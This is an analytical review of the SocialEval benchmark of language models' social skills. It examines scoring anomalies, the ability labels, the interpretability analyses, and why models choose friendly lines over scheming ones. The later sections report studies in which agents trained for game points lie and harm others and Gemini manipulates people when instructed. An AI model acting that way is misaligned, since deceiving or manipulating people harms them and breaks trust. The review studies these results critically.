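Scores on those ten scripts are noisy. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, scored 28.21% in English, higher than any other model and five points above the larger o1. In Chinese, o1-mini scored 20.10%, below o1, DeepSeek-R1 and both Claude models.

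### Scores that ten scripts cannot produce

The reported percentages also don't fit a score of 0 or 1 per script. On ten scripts, a model could score 20% or 30% but nothing in between, yet Chen and colleagues report 22.42% for Claude 3 Sonnet on the ten Chinese induction scripts. The overall scores don't fit either. DeepSeek-R1 has 47.11%, but 72 successes out of 153 scripts would give 47.06% and 73 would give 47.71%.

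Averaging over repeated runs is unlikely to fully explain these scores. A model would need at least 33 runs through the ten scripts to average 22.42%, and GLM-4 would need at least 182 runs through the same scripts to average 20.05%. Repeated runs would be good practice, because models often answer differently when asked again, but the only repetition Chen and colleagues mention is the three shuffles at each choice.

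Perhaps they calculated a ratio within each script, counting something other than complete playthroughs, and then averaged the ratios. Their label for the score, "average goal achievement ratio", would fit. However, neither the paper nor the description accompanying their published code explains the fractions. The human scores don't have this problem, since 37.5% is 15 successes in 40 attempts. It is therefore possible that people and models were scored by different rules.

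At least one average is also wrong. Llama-3.3-70B's results in Chinese are 16.19% for induction and 16.42% for conflict, but the reported average is 17.87%, which is higher than both.

Large models still beat small ones, and people still beat both, but these issues affect the precision of the scores. If each script contributes a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, results may vary less between scripts than the standard errors above assume, and the scores may be steadier. Even so, a reader cannot interpret a difference of a few tenths of a point without knowing what a point represents.

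### When a writer decides what counts as success

Even a perfectly precise score would only measure how often a model reaches the ending the writers marked. The average person missed that ending 38% of the time in Chinese and 45% in English. Either the scripts are hard, or the marked endings are partly arbitrary and sensible people failed because they expected a reaction other than the scripted one.

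The first defence of the scripts is that Chen and colleagues' inspections, which had a 95% agreement rate, should have caught most endings that contradict the preceding scene.

But an inspector sees the consequences when reading the script, while a player has to choose before seeing them. Many outcomes that nobody could have predicted seem reasonable afterwards. An inspector who accepts that the bullies beat Ming Qin could have accepted the opposite ending just as easily. A test of social judgement needs endings that a perceptive player could foresee, and checking a script for coherence doesn't show that they could.

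A better defence of the scripts is that disagreements compound over a story. If people chose the right line about 85% of the time, as their Chinese score implies, they agreed with the writers on most individual choices. The same calculation gives about 53% for a random player, so the scripts are not entirely arbitrary. People's failures could come from one disputed choice in an otherwise sensible story, and compounding makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

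Chen and colleagues may already have the data to tell whether their scripts are hard or arbitrary. Their 20 participants also each answered 160 questions about interpersonal abilities. If the scripts are hard but fair, people who did well on the questions should have reached more of the marked endings, and people who succeeded in one script should have tended to succeed in others. If a script is arbitrary, success in it should be unrelated to success elsewhere. A script would be especially suspect if most people chose the same "wrong" line, because most participants would then have disagreed with the writers. Makers of situational judgment tests often use this kind of evidence to set their scoring.

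Some of the same researchers later took a different view of right answers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning*, describe social situations as full of ambiguous cues that "rarely yield a definitive outcome". They therefore trained and tested models on which of several responses seemed more plausible, without fixing a correct one. They took 500 test situations from Reddit posts and had experts compare pairs of responses. The experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This result is compatible with SocialEval, because SocialEval's writers could make their candidate utterances clearly different, whereas the experts often had to compare several competent answers. But it suggests that SocialEval's inspectors agreed so highly partly because they were checking a finished story.

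A test doesn't have to rely on the scenario writer's judgment of success if the goal can be measured numerically. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, which is unrelated to the video-game test with a similar name, has models arrange meetings and buy goods on a user's behalf. One score measures how much of the available value the model secured for the user, and another measures how careful its process was. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models completed nearly all of their tasks, but in the buying tasks most of them left nearly all of the value to the seller.

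If a completed purchase scored 1 and anything else scored 0, those models would have had almost perfect scores. SocialEval's scoring has the same problem, because it counts an ending that barely meets the goal as much as one that meets it fully. A test can use a price to measure how good the result was, but few of the goals in SocialEval's stories involve one.

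## Scoring individual abilities

Chen and colleagues use SocialEval's 2,493 multiple-choice questions to find out which social skills a model lacks. Each ability, such as persuasive skill or anger management, gets its own score, which is the percentage of questions in which the model picks the line that expresses that ability. Answers are either right or wrong, so a line that is almost persuasive earns no credit.

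### From a questionnaire to labels on dialogue

The 32 abilities come from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI), a questionnaire for people that the psychologist Christopher Soto and colleagues published in 2022. It has 192 items, six for each ability. Each item describes something a person might do, and respondents rate how well they can do it, from 1 ("not at all well") to 5 ("exceptionally well"). *Social, Emotional, and Behavioral Skills*, a study of 12- to 19-year-olds, quotes the sample items in the table below.

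| Group | Abilities | A BESSI item | Estimated share of SocialEval's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engagement | Leadership, persuasion, conversation, self-expression, energy regulation | "Lead a group of people" | 18% |
| Cooperation | Teamwork, trust, perspective-taking, social warmth, ethical competence | "Understand how other people feel" | 21% |
| Self-management | Management of tasks, time, details and responsibilities; organisation, consistency, goal regulation, rule-following, decision-making, adaptability, independence, self-reflection | "Plan out my time" | 40% |
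| Emotional resilience | Regulation of stress, anger, confidence and impulses; optimism | "Calm down when I'm feeling anxious" | 14% |
| Innovation | Abstract thinking, creativity, artistic skill, cultural competence, information processing | "Understand abstract ideas" | 7% |

The shares in the last column are the weights that best reproduce SocialEval's overall scores from its scores for the five groups.

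BESSI measures skills rather than personality traits. The World Bank's *Toward an Integrative Model and Agenda for Social Emotional and Behavioral Skills*, a technical report by BESSI's developers, defines a skill as what someone can do and a trait as what someone tends to do. A shy person may be able to run a meeting well but still avoid doing so.

There is good evidence that the questionnaire is consistent. Lechner, Knopf and colleagues (2022), in *The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)*, tested a German version on two samples of about a thousand people each and found much the same five groups of skills as in English. The skills correlated with each other at 0.49 on average, so people who rated themselves highly on one skill tended to rate themselves highly on others, but the skills remained distinct. None correlated with intelligence above 0.20. That looks better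 than the results of the old written tests of social intelligence, but the correlations may be low because people misjudge their own skills. Lechner and colleagues point out that even for mental ability, self-ratings and test results often correlate at only about 0.30.

SocialEval uses BESSI's list of skills to label lines of dialogue, but drops BESSI's questions and rating scale. The evidence that BESSI works for people therefore doesn't apply to SocialEval, because it concerns how people answer 192 questions about themselves. However, Lechner and colleagues note a shortage of objective tests of these skills, and a multiple-choice test at least doesn't rely on self-assessment.

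Chen and colleagues call all 32 abilities interpersonal, but BESSI's developers do not. BESSI also covers how people regulate their emotions, pursue goals and learn. Some of these skills do affect other people, such as when someone loses their temper or breaks a promise at work. Artistic skill is harder to call interpersonal. In SocialEval's sample question, a traveller called Kobei has to choose between an aquarium and a haunted house, and the most fitting answer is to praise the colours and shapes of sea creatures. Kobei can do this without understanding anybody. Artistic skill also has the weakest average correlation with the other skills in BESSI (0.32).

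The sample question on time management has the opposite problem. It asks how Wei Qing, a newly appointed courtier in ancient China, should use his time at the palace, and the most fitting answer is that he must quickly make friends there. That answer is a sensible social judgement but has little to do with managing time.

Only the social engagement and cooperation groups are mainly about dealing with other people, and together they make up about 39% of the questions. Self-management makes up about 40%, partly because Chen and colleagues added three skills to it (adaptability, independence and self-reflection) that belonged to none of the five groups in the original BESSI results.

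### How a question works

Each question starts from a candidate utterance and an ability it expresses. The writers base the question on that ability's definition and add several distractors. All 32 published examples have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model is given the character's profile and goal, the dialogue so far, the question and the options. There are more questions than candidate utterances, of which the scripts contain roughly 1,800, because one line can express several abilities.

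The instruction in the prompt is to choose "the correct answer", not the line most likely to achieve the character's goal. The correct answer can even be a line that ruins the character's chances. A model that picked Ming Qin's calm refusal as an example of confidence regulation would answer the ability question correctly, even though that line gets him beaten up in the story.

In one example, Christine is a pupil at a Catholic school in Sacramento, and her story closely resembles the film *Lady Bird*. She wants to attend an Ivy League university on the East Coast, which her family can hardly afford. Her friend Julie asks if she wants to go to a party at Tony's house the next night. The question, which is about task management, is how Christine can show her ability to "consistently accomplish tasks and commit to her long-term goals".

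| Option | Christine's reply, in brief | Key words repeated from the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | She has to complete the tasks she set herself, so she will skip the party and watch a film with Julie another time. | "Tasks" |
| B | She will read some prize-winning scripts tonight and discuss them with the Drama Club's president tomorrow, because success in drama would help her application. | None |
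| C | She has to talk to her mother tonight about her determination to study on the East Coast and her long-term goals. | "Long-term goals" |
| D | Tony would distract her from her tasks and delay her long-term goals, so she is keeping away from him. | "Tasks" and "long-term goals" |

The best answer is B, the only option in which Christine describes particular tasks and explains how they serve her goal. It is also the only option that repeats none of the question's key words. A model that only matched words would choose D. The distractors are good because they expose a model that recognizes the topic but not what Christine is doing.

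Option A is not obviously wrong, though. SocialEval defines task management as the focus and discipline to complete tasks on time, and giving up a party to finish one's work fits that definition well. Long-term goals are not part of the definition, but they appear in the sample question for another ability, capacity for consistency, which asks how a young revolutionary can express his dedication to them. If questions about two abilities ask for nearly the same thing, a difference between the two scores is hard to interpret.

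Chen and colleagues found some evidence that a small model is misled by repeated words. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly and identified the 30 words it gave the most attention (the weight a model puts on each earlier word as it produces the next). Two people listed the words they had relied on for the same questions. The model focused on options whose meaning resembled the question, even when they were wrong, while the people focused on whatever made an option wrong. In Christine's case, a careful reader would notice that option C includes a talk with her mother but no completed task. The comparison is only suggestive, because it leaves out the questions the model got right, and a model can give a word a lot of attention without basing its answer on it.

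### How people and models did

The best models came much closer to people on these questions than in the stories. The table gives percentage scores, first in Chinese and then in English.

| Ability group | Average person | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engagement | 79.51 / 82.16 | 77.28 / 76.34 | 77.49 / 76.48 | 76.24 / 74.67 | 68.93 / 64.55 | 61.04 / 59.79 | 41.67 / 40.59 |
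| Cooperation | 82.65 / 84.57 | 83.52 / 81.87 | 84.46 / 82.46 | 82.44 / 80.76 | 75.69 / 73.46 | 62.63 / 57.61 | 51.47 / 50.15 |
| Self-management | 80.46 / 74.53 | 75.24 / 73.38 | 74.61 / 72.48 | 75.12 / 73.11 | 68.28 / 64.59 | 59.47 / 55.02 | 50.64 / 49.54 |
| Emotional resilience | 78.61 / 79.06 | 78.06 / 76.62 | 76.94 / 72.37 | 78.10 / 76.57 | 71.24 / 65.17 | 63.42 / 59.15 | 59.76 / 57.48 |
| Innovation | 76.84 / 79.91 | 75.19 / 73.22 | 75.16 / 72.13 | 74.99 / 73.12 | 68.95 / 64.41 | 56.82 / 51.72 | 42.41 / 41.41 |
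| Overall | 80.22 / 79.08 | 77.62 / 75.44 | 77.57 / 75.27 | 77.27 / 75.49 | 70.41 / 66.51 | 60.78 / 56.79 | 49.82 / 48.52 |

With 2,493 questions, the standard error of a leading model's overall score is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the goal achievement score. The top three models are within 0.35 points of one another in Chinese and 0.22 in English, so they are effectively tied. Baichuan2-7B, the weakest of the 28 models, scored about twice as high as it would have by guessing.

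People outscored the best model by 2.6 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English. As with the stories, the precision of the human average depends on whether everyone got the same questions. Its standard error is between about 0.7 and 3 points. At the low end, both leads are probably real, but at the high end neither is convincing.

Claude 3 Opus scored higher than the average person on cooperation in Chinese, with 84.46% against 82.65%, and DeepSeek-R1 did too. The lead is too small to mean much, since the combined standard error is at least 2 points, and people scored higher than both models in English. The questions ask which line expresses trust or teamwork, and a ruthless player could answer them all correctly, so high scores don't show that models prefer prosocial behaviour, although Chen and colleagues interpret them that way.

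The finding that every model trails the average person in Chinese depends on counting skills such as organisation and time management as "interpersonal". If only the social engagement and cooperation questions counted, Claude 3 Opus and the average person would both score about 81.2% in Chinese. In English, the average person would still lead by about 4 points.

### One general score or 32 separate ones?

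Scores for the five groups of abilities mostly rise and fall together, so a single overall score captures most of the information in them. In the main experiment, eight models (the six closed ones and the two from DeepSeek) beat all eleven others in Chinese in every group except emotional resilience, where Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Sonnet. The group scores still add some information about individual models' strengths and weaknesses. The weaker models vary more from group to group. Baichuan2-7B, for example, scored 18 points higher on emotional resilience than on social engagement, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

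The 32 separate scores are much less precise. Each ability has 78 questions on average, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are spread unevenly, which makes the scores for the rarer abilities even less precise.

It is also hard to explain why, in Chinese, 27 of the 28 models' scores for the 12 self-management skills fall in exactly the same order as the average person's. From highest to lowest, the order is organisation, time management, adaptability, decision-making, responsibility management, detail management, independence, task management, goal regulation, rule-following, self-reflection and consistency. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which swaps two neighbouring skills whose scores differ by 0.05 points. The average person's English scores follow the same order.

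Some agreement is natural because everybody finds certain questions hard, but many of the gaps between skills are far smaller than the value of one question, which is more than a percentage point for a typical skill. o1 scored 79.45% on organisation and 79.44% on time management, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 72.30% on adaptability and 72.29% on decision-making. With gaps this small, the order of the two skills should vary between models. In the other four groups, too, the Chinese scores of Llama-3.1-8B and the average person put the skills in the same order.

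Chen and colleagues don't comment on this pattern, which seems more likely to come from how they calculated or compiled the figures than from the models themselves. The figures have other oddities. For example, DeepSeek-R1's innovation score in Chinese is about two points lower than its scores on the five innovation skills imply. The questions are public, so anyone could run the models again and check. Until someone does, the overall and group scores are usable with some caution, but the 32 separate scores aren't reliable enough to show that a model is, for example, better at organising than at reflecting on itself.

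### Recognising an ability is not using it

Most of the questions name or hint at the ability being tested. In 24 of the 32 published examples, the question contains a word from the ability's name or a closely related word. One asks what Yuri should say to persuade Anna, and another asks how Xiao Bai can show he is managing his anger. The model only has to recognise which line fits the description, without working out that the moment calls for persuasion or restraint. This is an easier test than the one Chen and colleagues describe, which is whether a model can "correctly use the abilities" in pursuit of a goal.

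Suppose Joan wants her van back from Victor. An ability question would ask which line shows that Joan understands Victor's point of view, and a model could easily pick the one in which she sympathises with him about the stress of moving house. On the telephone, Joan would have to notice that Victor is worried about the dented door, decide that sympathy will work better than a threat, and then find the words. A model answering the ability question doesn't have to notice the worry or decide how to respond to it, and it chooses from lines that are already written.

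A few questions require more of the model. In one, a young woman called Bai Yimu would love to go out for the evening but needs the time to investigate something, and the model must say how she should decide. The question doesn't mention impulse regulation, the ability it tests, so the model has to work out for itself that she should decline the invitation. This makes the question closer to a test of using the ability.

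Research on people suggests that the wording of such questions affects what they measure. Lechner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of situational judgment tests, which found a correlation of 0.32 with general intelligence when people had to identify the right response, but only 0.17 when they had to say what they would do. In people, knowing the right response is partly distinct from being inclined to act on it, and SocialEval's ability questions clearly test knowledge.

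The best models seem nearly as good as people at recognising social skills but worse at judging which one will work. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 trailed people by 2.6 points on the ability questions but by 14.7 points on the goal achievement score. Part of the second gap comes from errors compounding over a story, but the estimated gap per choice is still about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in their instructions and number of options.

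To test directly whether a model can use an ability, researchers could have it write its own line without telling it the ability's name, then ask raters who do not know which ability to expect which ones the line expresses. Chen and colleagues came close when they gave models the list of 32 abilities and asked for a line that used one of them. But their annotators judged only whether the new line was similar in meaning to a prewritten one.

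An easier check would use existing data to test, for every transition, whether models that recognise the ability in the successful line are also more likely to choose that line in the story. If they are not, the ability score cannot serve its purpose of explaining why a model fails in the stories.

### Do abilities have their own regions inside a model?

Chen and colleagues also looked for the abilities inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Using only questions that involved a single ability, they gave each model a question followed by its correct line. They then recorded the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, in the last layer at the last token (the final word or piece of a word). A method called t-SNE plots each list as a point on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together where possible.

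The five ability groups overlapped noticeably on the small model's map but formed clearer clusters on the large model's map. Chen and colleagues conclude that interpersonal abilities "tend to evolve into specific groups" as models grow.

The clusters may instead reflect the wording of the questions. A question about self-management tends to mention tasks, time or rules, while one about emotional resilience tends to mention stress or anger, and the model had just read those words. Any program that represents the topic of a text would separate such questions to some extent, and a larger model would probably do it better. Repeating the analysis with the correct lines alone, or with questions reworded to avoid the abilities' names, would help test this, but Chen and colleagues report neither. A t-SNE plot can also exaggerate the separation between groups, so a numerical measure of that separation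 would be stronger evidence.

A second analysis looked for parts of the model that matter more for one ability group than for another. It used the Wanda score, which researchers developed for pruning, the removal of parts of a model that it can do without. A layer of a model multiplies incoming signals by weights. The Wanda score for the connection from input j to output i is

score(i, j) = |W(i, j)| × |h(j)|,

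where W(i, j) is the connection's weight and h(j) is the signal entering it. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of −0.1 that receives a signal of 4 scores only 0.4.

Chen and colleagues averaged these scores over all the questions in a group, then over blocks of 256 by 256 connections, and kept each group's highest-scoring blocks. To compare cooperation with emotional resilience, for example, they removed the blocks that the two groups shared and plotted the rest. The remaining regions were sparse in the small model and denser in the large one. Chen and colleagues interpreted these regions as "ability-specific partitions", similar to functional areas in the human brain.

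The method itself produces some of the separation. Suppose that cooperation and emotional resilience each have 100 top blocks and share 90 of them. Removing the shared blocks leaves ten for each ability, and those ten cannot overlap, so the plot would show two separate regions despite the 90 shared blocks. Readers need to know how many blocks the groups shared to interpret the plot, but Chen and colleagues do not report this number.

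Another weakness of the comparison with the brain is that the order of neurons in a model's layer is arbitrary, whereas neighbouring areas of a brain are physically close. Shuffling the neurons along with their connections would scatter the regions on the plot without changing the model's answers. The averages over blocks also depend on this order. The denser regions in the large model may partly reflect its size, since its layers contain about four times as many blocks.

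Neither analysis shows that a model uses these regions to answer the questions. Showing that requires an intervention, such as switching off the supposed cooperation region and checking whether the cooperation score falls while the other scores hold steady. Chen and colleagues report no such experiment, although the 2024 study from which they took the subtraction step used pruning to test how fragile models' safety training is.

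Even a successful intervention would need to be repeated with reworded questions as a control. If switching off the region lowered the cooperation score only on questions containing words like "trust" or "teamwork", the region would be helping the model to read those words. If the score also fell on questions without them, that would be stronger evidence linking the region to cooperation itself.

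## Why models choose the friendly line and miss the goal

The models tested in SocialEval fell furthest behind people in stories where the main character works against somebody. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, reached the goal in 54.3% of prosocial scripts, 32.2% of competition scripts and 28.0% of antisocial ones. The average person managed 64.9%, 55.0% and 51.3%. The gap roughly doubles, from 11 percentage points in prosocial scripts to 23 in the other two kinds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a preference for friendly behaviour, even when it keeps the character from reaching the goal. They may be right, but the scores would look much the same if models misjudged people, or if the writers let firmness succeed more often than it does in life.

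### Where the gap is widest

The averages for the three groups hide large differences between the seven orientations.

| Orientation | Average person, Chinese (%) | DeepSeek-R1, Chinese (%) | Gap, Chinese (points) | Gap, English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 60.0 | 57.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 60.0 | 54.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Assistance | 70.0 | 54.3 | 16 | 2 |
| Altruism | 70.0 | 52.4 | 18 | 19 |
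| Competition | 55.0 | 32.2 | 23 | 9 |
| Induction | 65.0 | 26.9 | 38 | 35 |
| Conflict | 37.5 | 30.5 | 7 | 11 |

Almost all of the antisocial gap comes from induction, in which the main character leads somebody else into a loss. Both DeepSeek-R1 and people did badly in conflict stories, which involve open hostility. The model therefore seems particularly weak at scheming rather than at hostility in general.

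The altruism scripts don't fit the idea that models are simply too nice. Their main character gives something up for others, yet DeepSeek-R1 trailed people by 18 points in Chinese and 19 in English. One possible reason is that these scripts require about four choices instead of three, so errors compound further. The competition results are also hard to explain, because the gap shrinks to 9 points in English, where people's score fell from 55% to 40%. There were so few scripts and players that only the induction gap is probably too large to be noise.

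Luck doesn't explain the models' low scores on the competition scripts. By the earlier estimate, a player choosing plot lines at random would succeed in about 17% of them and 13% of the prosocial scripts, so the competition scripts should be slightly easier.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more distinctly prosocial than people. They report that their human players felt able to adapt to any character they were given, which would explain why people did as well in induction stories as in prosocial ones. But high scores alone don't establish a preference, so evidence of one has to come from the lines the models chose.

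### Friendly lines that lead to failure

Chen and colleagues labelled every candidate utterance positive, neutral or negative, according to the feelings, thoughts and actions it expresses. In the story of Joan's van, the label would presumably be positive for telling Victor to keep the van as long as he likes, neutral for mentioning the market stall, and negative for threatening to report the van stolen.

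They then compared ten models with people in scripts where the models failed and people succeeded. They kept only scripts with a single successful ending, and looked at transitions where a model and a person chose lines with different labels that led to different endings. At these transitions, the models chose positive lines more often than people did. Models whose mix of choices was closer to the human mix also tended to have higher goal achievement scores.

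Limiting the comparison to one successful ending makes it clear which player went wrong. But looking only at the models' failures can make a model seem to prefer friendly lines when it doesn't. Suppose 100 transitions each offer a friendly line and a firm one, and the firm line is right in 60 of them. A model with no preference that errs a quarter of the time will wrongly choose the friendly line 15 times and the firm line 10 times. Friendly lines will then make up 60% of its mistakes, while the people who succeeded at those same points will have chosen the firm line 60% of the time.

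Chen and colleagues also checked the choices in all the scripts, including those where models succeeded, and found that models again chose more positive lines than people did. This is better evidence of a real preference because it doesn't depend on selecting failures. Some doubt remains because an early friendly choice can lead to later scenes that offer different lines. The fairest comparison would use every transition that both a model and a person reached, whether or not they went on to succeed.

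Even if models prefer positive lines, that preference may not explain the induction scores, because deception often sounds friendly. If Joan wanted to talk Victor into an overpriced rental, her best line might be a warm offer to help him find a van. A preference for pleasant wording would lead a model to choose that line, so a model that rejects it must either be avoiding the harm behind the offer or failing to recognize how the trick would work.

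### Three explanations and how to test them

A model might choose the friendly line because it misjudges people and expects kindness to work. Or it might know that a harsher line would work but avoid it because of safety training, in which a company trains a model to give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. The model may also judge people well, but the scenario writers favoured firmness, perhaps because a character who stands up for himself makes a better story. They didn't always favour it, since Ming Qin's calm refusal gets him beaten.

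Each explanation predicts different results in experiments that nobody seems to have run on SocialEval.

| Experiment | The model misjudges people | The model avoids harmful lines | The writers favour firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which line would work for somebody else | It still picks the friendly line | It picks the line that succeeds in the script | It still picks the friendly line |
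| Ask people who haven't read on what each line would lead to | They agree with the writers | They agree with the writers | They often agree with the model |
| Compare versions of the model from before and after safety training | They differ only if training changed what the model expects of people | The earlier version picks harmful lines more often | They make similar choices |

For the experiment in the top row, researchers would describe Joan's situation to the model and ask it only to predict which line would get her the van back, not to speak for her or recommend a line. If it scored much higher than it did as Joan, that would be strong evidence that it had known which lines would work but didn't choose them. If it gave the same wrong answers, researchers would need fresh human readers to determine whether the model or the script was at fault.

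Chen and colleagues already have some relevant data, because their prompt makes the model explain each choice before giving it. They report no analysis of these explanations. A model that avoids harm might write that a threat would succeed but would be wrong, while one that misjudges people might write that kindness will win them over. The explanations could only be supporting evidence, because a model's stated reasons are not always its real ones.

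The comparison of a model before and after safety training is the hardest to interpret, because training can change both how the model predicts people will behave and which lines it avoids. Researchers would therefore need to collect predictions as well as choices from each version.

### Villains, bargainers and models without safety training

Role-play tests show a similar weakness in newer models. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used a judge model to deduct points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who put themselves first but don't necessarily mean harm. This resembles the drop in SocialEval's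 competition scripts.

The models could still write hostile dialogue. In one scene, a cunning fairy queen tries to get into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match, with open insults from the queen and physical threats from the king. In SocialEval, too, the gap between models and people was much larger for induction than for conflict. This pattern might result from training against deceit or from a lack of skill at plotting.

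Yi and colleagues blame safety training, though they didn't test any model before and after it. They argue that models known for strong safety training suffer most, and cite the Claude models, which ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 on villains despite high scores as general chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-max did worse than any of the Claude models. The analysis of character traits doesn't clearly support their explanation either. Among villains, the judge deducted more on average for characters described as loyal (3.74) than for manipulative ones (3.39), even though nothing in safety training discourages loyalty.

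Asking models to reason before they wrote didn't help either. Their villain scores were 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without. If models failed only because they hadn't thought through what a villain would do, reasoning should have raised the scores. This is slight evidence against misjudgement as the cause, though reasoning can't supply knowledge of people that a model lacks.

Bargaining experiments give mixed evidence. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes 2,700 simulated games between models told to be greedy, fair or selfless. The greedy players nearly always picked greedy strategies, but the outcomes fell short of what greed should produce. The paper suggests cooperative training as the cause. However,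 the selfless players also fell short of their norm, which a bias towards generosity wouldn't explain. SocialEval's altruism scripts raise the same problem for that explanation.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models acting as sellers often disobeyed their instructions by revealing the lowest price they would accept. Keeping that price private harms nobody, so revealing it looks more like poor strategy than moral restraint, although a trained habit of openness could have the same effect.

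*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the closest existing comparison of models before and after they are trained to give answers people approve of. It covers 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version its developer later trained in this way. Each model predicted 10,050 real decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's actual decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model also did better in 105 of 108 comparisons in which the prompt explicitly asked the model to predict what a human would do.

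The result reversed when players had no shared history. In one-off games, the trained version predicted people better in 57 of 71 pairs. It was also better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 pairs to 32, but worse from the second round onwards, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of, while real players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges as a game goes on.

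If this carries over to SocialEval, safety training may cause the misjudgement, so the two explanations are compatible. A trained model could actually predict that kindness will work because it has learned what people approve of rather than what they do. SocialEval's connected scenes are also more like repeated games than one-off ones. But predicting whether a buyer will accept an offer is very different from choosing what to say to a bully, and the study tested open models with up to roughly 70 billion parameters. The study makes it plausible that training causes misjudgement, but it does not show that this explains any SocialEval score.

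A competition with no scripted endings gives mixed evidence on whether the writers were right to reward firmness. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating models, which then played about 120,000 negotiations against one another. Models with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they made, while models with more dominant instructions got more out of theirs.

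So the friendly line is better for reaching any agreement, and the firm line is better for getting a good price. Joan only needs her van back by Saturday, which is a reason to be friendly. A script that rewarded threats would be more suspect in her situation than in haggling over a rental fee. This evidence comes from negotiations between copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't establish how people would respond.

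### Scoring success and harm separately

SocialEval scores a failure as 0 whether the character gave up the goal to spare someone or insulted everyone and still lost. MACHIAVELLI, an older collection of branching games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, distinguishes these cases. It contains 134 human-written text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which a model chooses among several actions. The games award points and achievements, while separate labels record harm, such as deception, stealing, killing, gaining power over others or making other characters worse off.

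Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to collect points tended to lie and hurt others when doing so earned points. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, reports that GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between ethical behaviour and success. These are early results, but scoring ethical behaviour and success separately is still useful.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and ethical violations on a scale where an agent choosing at random scores 100.

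| Agent | Points (%) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered away from harm | 15.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 |
| Llama 2, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 |

Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, broke ethical rules about as often as an agent choosing at random, so its low score reflects a lack of skill rather than a refusal to act unethically. The agent trained for points had far more success and did far more harm. Unlike Llama 2, it had practised on each game for 50,000 steps, so the table doesn't compare their general social abilities.

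The table also shows that an agent can succeed without doing so much harm. An agent penalised for harmful actions during training kept 93% of the points and avoided most of the extra violations. Mujtaba and colleagues propose steering an already trained agent instead, by combining its preferences with those of a program that recognises one kind of harm, such as deception. This avoids retraining, but at the setting in the table the steered agent lost nearly half the points and committed only slightly fewer total violations than the penalised agent. Steering worked better on the harm it targeted. When the target was deception, deception fell from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the penalised agent. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, also cite results from text games as evidence that a built-in conscience or an ethical instruction makes agents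 behave better.

SocialEval could adopt the same approach by labelling each line for the harm it does. Its existing positive and negative labels would miss the harm in Joan's warm offer to find Victor an overpriced rental, which would count as friendly. A harm score would help distinguish a model that fails because it avoids hurting people from one that hurts them and fails anyway. To show whether the harmless failure was deliberate, the model would also have to predict which line would have worked.

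### Is a higher antisocial score better?

Whether a model should do well in the induction scripts depends on its job. A novelist's assistant has to write convincing liars, and a researcher who uses models as stand-ins for people needs them to lie roughly as often as people do. A model that warns users about fraud has to understand how fraudsters act but never has to act like one. Readiness to lead others into a loss would be a defect in a model that negotiates or sends messages on somebody's behalf. For most of these uses, the ideal model could predict which deception would succeed but would decline to use it outside fiction. SocialEval's single score penalises such a model if it also declines to deceive within the story.

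The low competition scores are easier to regard as a fault, except where the winning line is dishonest. Many people have good reasons to want help beating a rival to a job or a contract, and a model that always advised them to give way would serve them badly.

Newer models will manipulate people if instructed to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had Gemini 3 Pro talk to people about public policy, finance and health while pursuing a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, a judge model found manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them. When the model had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. SocialEval's prompt also gives a goal without mentioning tactics, so its antisocial scores might rise if the prompt explicitly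 allowed deceit. Akbulut and colleagues also found that frequent manipulation didn't reliably change more minds, which is another reason to measure conduct and success separately.

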